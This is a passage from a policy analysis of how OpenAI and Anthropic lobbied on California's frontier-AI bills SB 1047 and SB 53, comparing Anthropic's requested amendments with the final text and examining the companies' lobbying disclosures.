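A year later, OpenAI no longer argued that California should leave frontier AI alone. Wiener had a new and milder bill, SB 53, before the Legislature. On August 11, 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to have California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He also wanted smaller developers to be exempt from rules that large companies could bear more easily.

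Lehane repeated much of Kwon's reasoning in this letter. He wrote that national bodies could use their access to sensitive information to carry out tests that a state "simply cannot do", and that inconsistent rules would help China. But he accepted that California could have requirements, and wrote that the European code already contained many similar ones.

The proposal would have suited OpenAI very well. The company had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under Lehane's wording, a developer would qualify by signing a framework or making an agreement, even if it did not keep to the terms. A federal agreement with few obligations might have satisfied Californian law.

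California passed SB 53 later that year. In January 2026 OpenAI hired Ann O'Leary, Newsom's former chief of staff, to lead its global policy work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). By May, Lehane was telling Politico about a strategy he called "reverse federalism", in which OpenAI would encourage large states to pass matching laws until these amounted to a national standard. He said OpenAI had been particularly successful in California and New York by working through the governors. A spokesperson for Newsom rejected any suggestion that one company had engineered the governor's decisions.

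Lehane took data privacy as his model. Industry lobbyists had secured near-identical privacy laws in many states while Congress did nothing. Wiener had cited data privacy in 2024 to argue that states should not wait for Congress.

OpenAI's reported spending in Sacramento hardly changed, at just over $155,000 in 2025, but its state policy staff has grown. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reported three senior hires in September 2026, two of them to cover the Northeast and the Southeast. Lobbying reports also leave out election spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that has spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of the lead sponsor of New York's AI law.

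OpenAI's willingness to work with the states raises the question of whether Kwon gave its real objection in 2024. Lehane says OpenAI still wanted a national standard, but the states were going to regulate anyway. Alternatively, OpenAI may have objected to the contents of SB 1047 more than Kwon acknowledged. The laws California and New York later passed are much easier for a developer to accept because, according to Politico, they avoid new liability and very large penalties.

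The second explanation fits OpenAI's position in Illinois less well. In May 2026 the company endorsed an Illinois bill that required independent audits of AI developers. SB 1047 would also have required these audits, but the California and New York laws do not. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a version without audits and said he was pleasantly surprised.

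## Anthropic: conditional support, amendments and a qualified verdict

Of the four developers, only Anthropic published a list of changes that would win its support for SB 1047. Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, sent the list on July 23, 2024 to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, and copied Wiener. He headed the letter "support if amended", a formal position in the California Legislature for those who reject a bill's current text but would accept it with specified changes.

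Anthropic (2024) promised support only if Wiener made every change it requested. If he made only some of them, the company "may or may not" support the bill, and it would not support the existing text.

### Liability after a catastrophe

Dempsey accepted much more of the bill's premise than Google, Meta or OpenAI did. He wrote that some regulation is needed because private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. He thought developers of covered models should have a safety and security protocol (SSP), be honest with the public about it and have a reason to make it work. Anthropic already had a similar plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Dempsey called such a plan a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

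Dempsey's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July bill, the state could seek large penalties from a developer whose SSP fell short of the required standard, even if nothing had gone wrong. He argued that nobody yet knew what a good SSP looked like. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own policy, and applying it to a product launch still exposed many ambiguities. State agencies with no experience of building these models might well demand the wrong precautions.

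Anthropic proposed requiring developers to write and publish a safety and security protocol (SSP) without letting the state decide its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its SSP, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the SSP would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If a defect in the SSP had materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had carried out the attack.

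The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to this kind of responsibility. Dempsey agreed that a laptop maker should not be held responsible for a terrorist who plans an attack on a laptop, because the maker cannot realistically prevent it. But he argued that developers can train an AI model to refuse to help, so they have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The argument is weaker for models with published weights, because other people can train them to stop refusing.

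Dempsey also expected the plan to appeal to people who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe. A skeptical developer could write a minimal SSP and would lose nothing if its doubts were correct.

This is also the plan's main weakness. The threat of liability does little to restrain a developer that is wrongly confident in its model, and such developers are among the most dangerous. A company also can't pay more than it has. Either a $500 million judgment or a $50 billion one would bankrupt a developer worth $200 million, so the larger disaster would give it no extra reason to be careful.

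### A weak SSP under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a covered model and adopts an SSP that barely tests whether the model can help hackers. Attackers later follow precise instructions from the model to knock out part of the power grid, causing $500 million in damage, which is enough to count as a critical harm.

Anthropic's account of the July bill matches the June text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised. Under the bill, the attorney general could have sought a penalty before the attack, on the ground that the SSP did not provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, or about $10 million in this case. The Frontier Model Division could have alerted the attorney general. After the attack, the attorney general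 could also have sought damages for the victims and an order to shut down or delete the model.

Under Anthropic's proposal, if the developer had published its weak SSP, followed it and described it truthfully, the state could not have acted before the attack unless the danger was imminent. After the attack, the developer would have been liable if the SSP fell short of best practice and the shortfall materially contributed to the damage. Dempsey did not say who could sue, but he described the plan as mostly a way to strengthen existing tort law, which lets victims bring their own cases.

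Under the final bill, the attorney general could have asked a court before the attack to order the developer to fix its SSP, but could not have sought a penalty without an imminent threat to public safety. An auditor might also have reported the defect. After the attack, the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million in penalties if the violation had caused the damage, as well as compensatory and punitive damages. The court would have considered the SSP's quality in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but they could still have sued under other laws.

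The maximum penalty in this example is 2 percent of the damage, so under the final bill most of the deterrence would have come from having to pay damages.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text from the California Legislature.

| Anthropic's request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for covered models | No Division, but the agency updates the computing thresholds, issues safety guidance and sets binding audit rules, all subject to a board's approval | Mostly granted |
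| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Yearly signed statement, with no perjury clause | Granted |
| Remove the uniform pricing rules | No such rules | Granted |
| Remove checks on customers who buy large amounts of cloud computing | Checks remain | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees, and to false statements about the SSP or failure to follow it | Covers contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks, and warnings about any dangerous model | Mostly refused |
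| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly granted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | Refused |

Anthropic's fine-tuning threshold would have differed from the final bill's for expensive models. For an original model that cost $500 million, Anthropic's threshold would have been $50 million, five times the final bill's dollar minimum.

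Anthropic got a few changes that are not in the table. Developers would publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the Division, and courts would consider its quality when judging reasonable care. But Wiener kept the catch-all category of "other grave harms", which Anthropic had called vague. Developers would also still have to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, although they would no longer have to specify the tests before training.

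It is harder to tell which changes Anthropic caused. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. This is good evidence that Anthropic's letter mattered, but others had asked for some of the same changes. The Chamber's coalition had attacked the Division and the perjury clause in March. In June, five weeks before Anthropic's letter, Wiener had promised the Assembly privacy committee further work on enforcement and whistleblower protection.

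In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, also credited conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups for the amendments. He attributed the end of uniform pricing to feedback from startups as well as larger companies.

Anthropic's influence is easiest to see in three distinctive provisions that closely follow Dempsey's letter: the use of SSP quality to judge reasonable care, the publication of the SSP, and the transfer of threshold-setting to the Government Operations Agency. Anthropic probably shaped these provisions, though someone else may have suggested them privately.

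Lovely reported in mid-August that Wiener's team liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's ideas but that Wiener hesitated to accept the central proposal, which was to give up pre-harm enforcement. The final bill compromised on this point.

### Amodei's letter to Newsom

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on August 21, the day OpenAI declared its opposition. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Amodei believed its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this".

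Amodei saw three main benefits in the bill. First, it would require every developer of a covered model to adopt a safety and security protocol (SSP) and be honest about it. Some developers still had no SSP, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety tests. Second, the bill would tie a developer's liability to the quality of its SSP. Third, it would give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. He thought companies like Anthropic could probably manage the burden.

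He also disagreed with OpenAI about waiting for federal regulation. He accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He wrote that serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

Amodei's first remaining concern was that the Government Operations Agency might dictate the contents of SSPs through auditors, which Anthropic had wanted to prevent. The agency's guidance on SSPs would not be binding, but its rules for auditors would be, and auditors would check compliance with all of a developer's duties, including the duty of reasonable care. Amodei did not expect the agency to use audits this way, and noted that developers would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, but he found the wording ambiguous.

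Amodei also worried that the attorney general could use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. Calvin answered that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the attorney general would find them hard to get. Even so, the August text had dropped the June text's express limit on injunctions, and Amodei had reason to want that limit back.

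He also complained about the refusals listed in the table, on cloud-customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the scope of whistleblower protection. He thought all these burdens would probably be manageable if the executive branch was "judicious" in applying the law. Newsom ran that branch, so the verdict depended partly on his officials.

Several press accounts made the letter sound more like an endorsement. Campus Technology ran the headline *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), and Ghaffary (2024) described Anthropic as a cautious supporter in a Bloomberg report. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relaying the account of anonymous supporters of the bill, wrote without the qualifier that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support".

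Amodei never wrote that Anthropic supported the amended bill, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it. Dempsey had promised support only if Wiener made every change, and Amodei said many were missing. Fortune described the letter more accurately when it reported that Anthropic remained wary of broad enforcement and extensive reporting duties. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists another set of amendments on August 22, so the text Amodei assessed was not quite final.

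"Cautious support" is still an understandable reading, because a governor who hears from a leading developer that a bill is probably worth its costs will take that as mild encouragement to sign.

### Did Anthropic weaken the bill or help it pass?

The July letter upset some of the bill's supporters. Lovely cited a Vox report that it was a "major disappointment" to safety groups, which had expected Anthropic to welcome oversight. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety seemed to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected to the looser liability rules, which it linked to Anthropic's recommendations.

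These critics had a point, because a law against dangerous practices is most useful before a disaster, and Anthropic wanted to leave the state with little power over a weak SSP until it had led to deaths or extensive property damage. Anthropic replied that the state did not yet know enough to tell a weak SSP from a strong one. That was a serious problem in 2024, but the argument is less convincing for an SSP so thin that any competent tester would reject it.

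Lovely also noted that Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, had told Vox in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". The funding and Clark's remark are reasons to read the letter skeptically, but they do not show that investors influenced it. Google opposed the bill, whereas Anthropic offered to accept a published SSP and some liability for attacks by other people.

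The opposite view is that Anthropic made the bill easier to pass. Dempsey blamed much of the opposition on provisions that did little for safety, and hoped removing them would win over more people. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the August changes "might make it more likely to pass". A week before the Assembly voted, Amodei's letter gave legislators a leading developer's assurance that companies could comply.

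There is little evidence that the amendments won over opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce still called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said "fine-tuning or clarification" could not fix it. Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed, and opposition in the Senate had grown since May. The amendments may have kept the support of wavering Assembly members, but the bill might have passed unamended, and the changes did not prevent the veto.

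Amodei told Newsom that the bill's supporters had underrated the importance of avoiding needless burdens "until very late in the process", and that this had helped the opposition grow.

### Anthropic's lobbying disclosures

Anthropic spent more than $200,000 lobbying California officials in 2025, the first year it reported such expenses, according to CalMatters. It outspent OpenAI that year. It had reported no lobbying expenses for 2024, when it did more than any other developer to change SB 1047 in ways outsiders can trace.

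CalMatters' finding covers spending, so it does not quite rule out a 2024 registration with no expenses. Only the registration filings in Cal-Access could show whether there was one.

A company can negotiate over a bill without appearing in Cal-Access. Most of the time spent drafting a long letter is not direct communication with officials, so Dempsey could have stayed below the threshold for an in-house lobbyist. He and Amodei may also have spent too little of any month on SB 1047 for their pay to count as reportable spending. How long they spent on it is not public. The lack of reported spending is consistent with the rules, but it is weak evidence of how hard Anthropic worked on the bill.

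### The endorsement of SB 53

On September 8, 2025, Anthropic gave Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the clear endorsement it had withheld from SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025). The main lesson it drew from the earlier attempt was to rely on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it blamed for SB 1047's troubles. Anthropic still preferred federal rules, but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

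In several ways, SB 53 resembles the bill Dempsey had asked for. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which is similar to an SSP, and face penalties if they break their own commitments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalize what it and many other developers already did. The law would therefore be a small burden on Anthropic and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety.

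Anthropic also wanted the state to go further. It asked for more detail about developers' tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. In 2024 it had tried to limit what state agencies could do, largely because it thought best practices were too unsettled.

But SB 53 lacks the central part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which was new liability for a catastrophe that a poor SSP helped to cause. Amodei had warned Newsom that transparency alone would let companies adopt "very weak" practices and face little more than public disapproval. He had called for stronger incentives, such as greater liability, private regulators or the regulation of insurance. Under SB 53 the state can penalize a developer for breaking its promises, but this has little effect if the developer promises little. Lawmakers also lowered the maximum civil penalty from $10 million, according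 to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Newsom signed the bill that September. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, gives one explanation for why it succeeded where SB 1047 failed.
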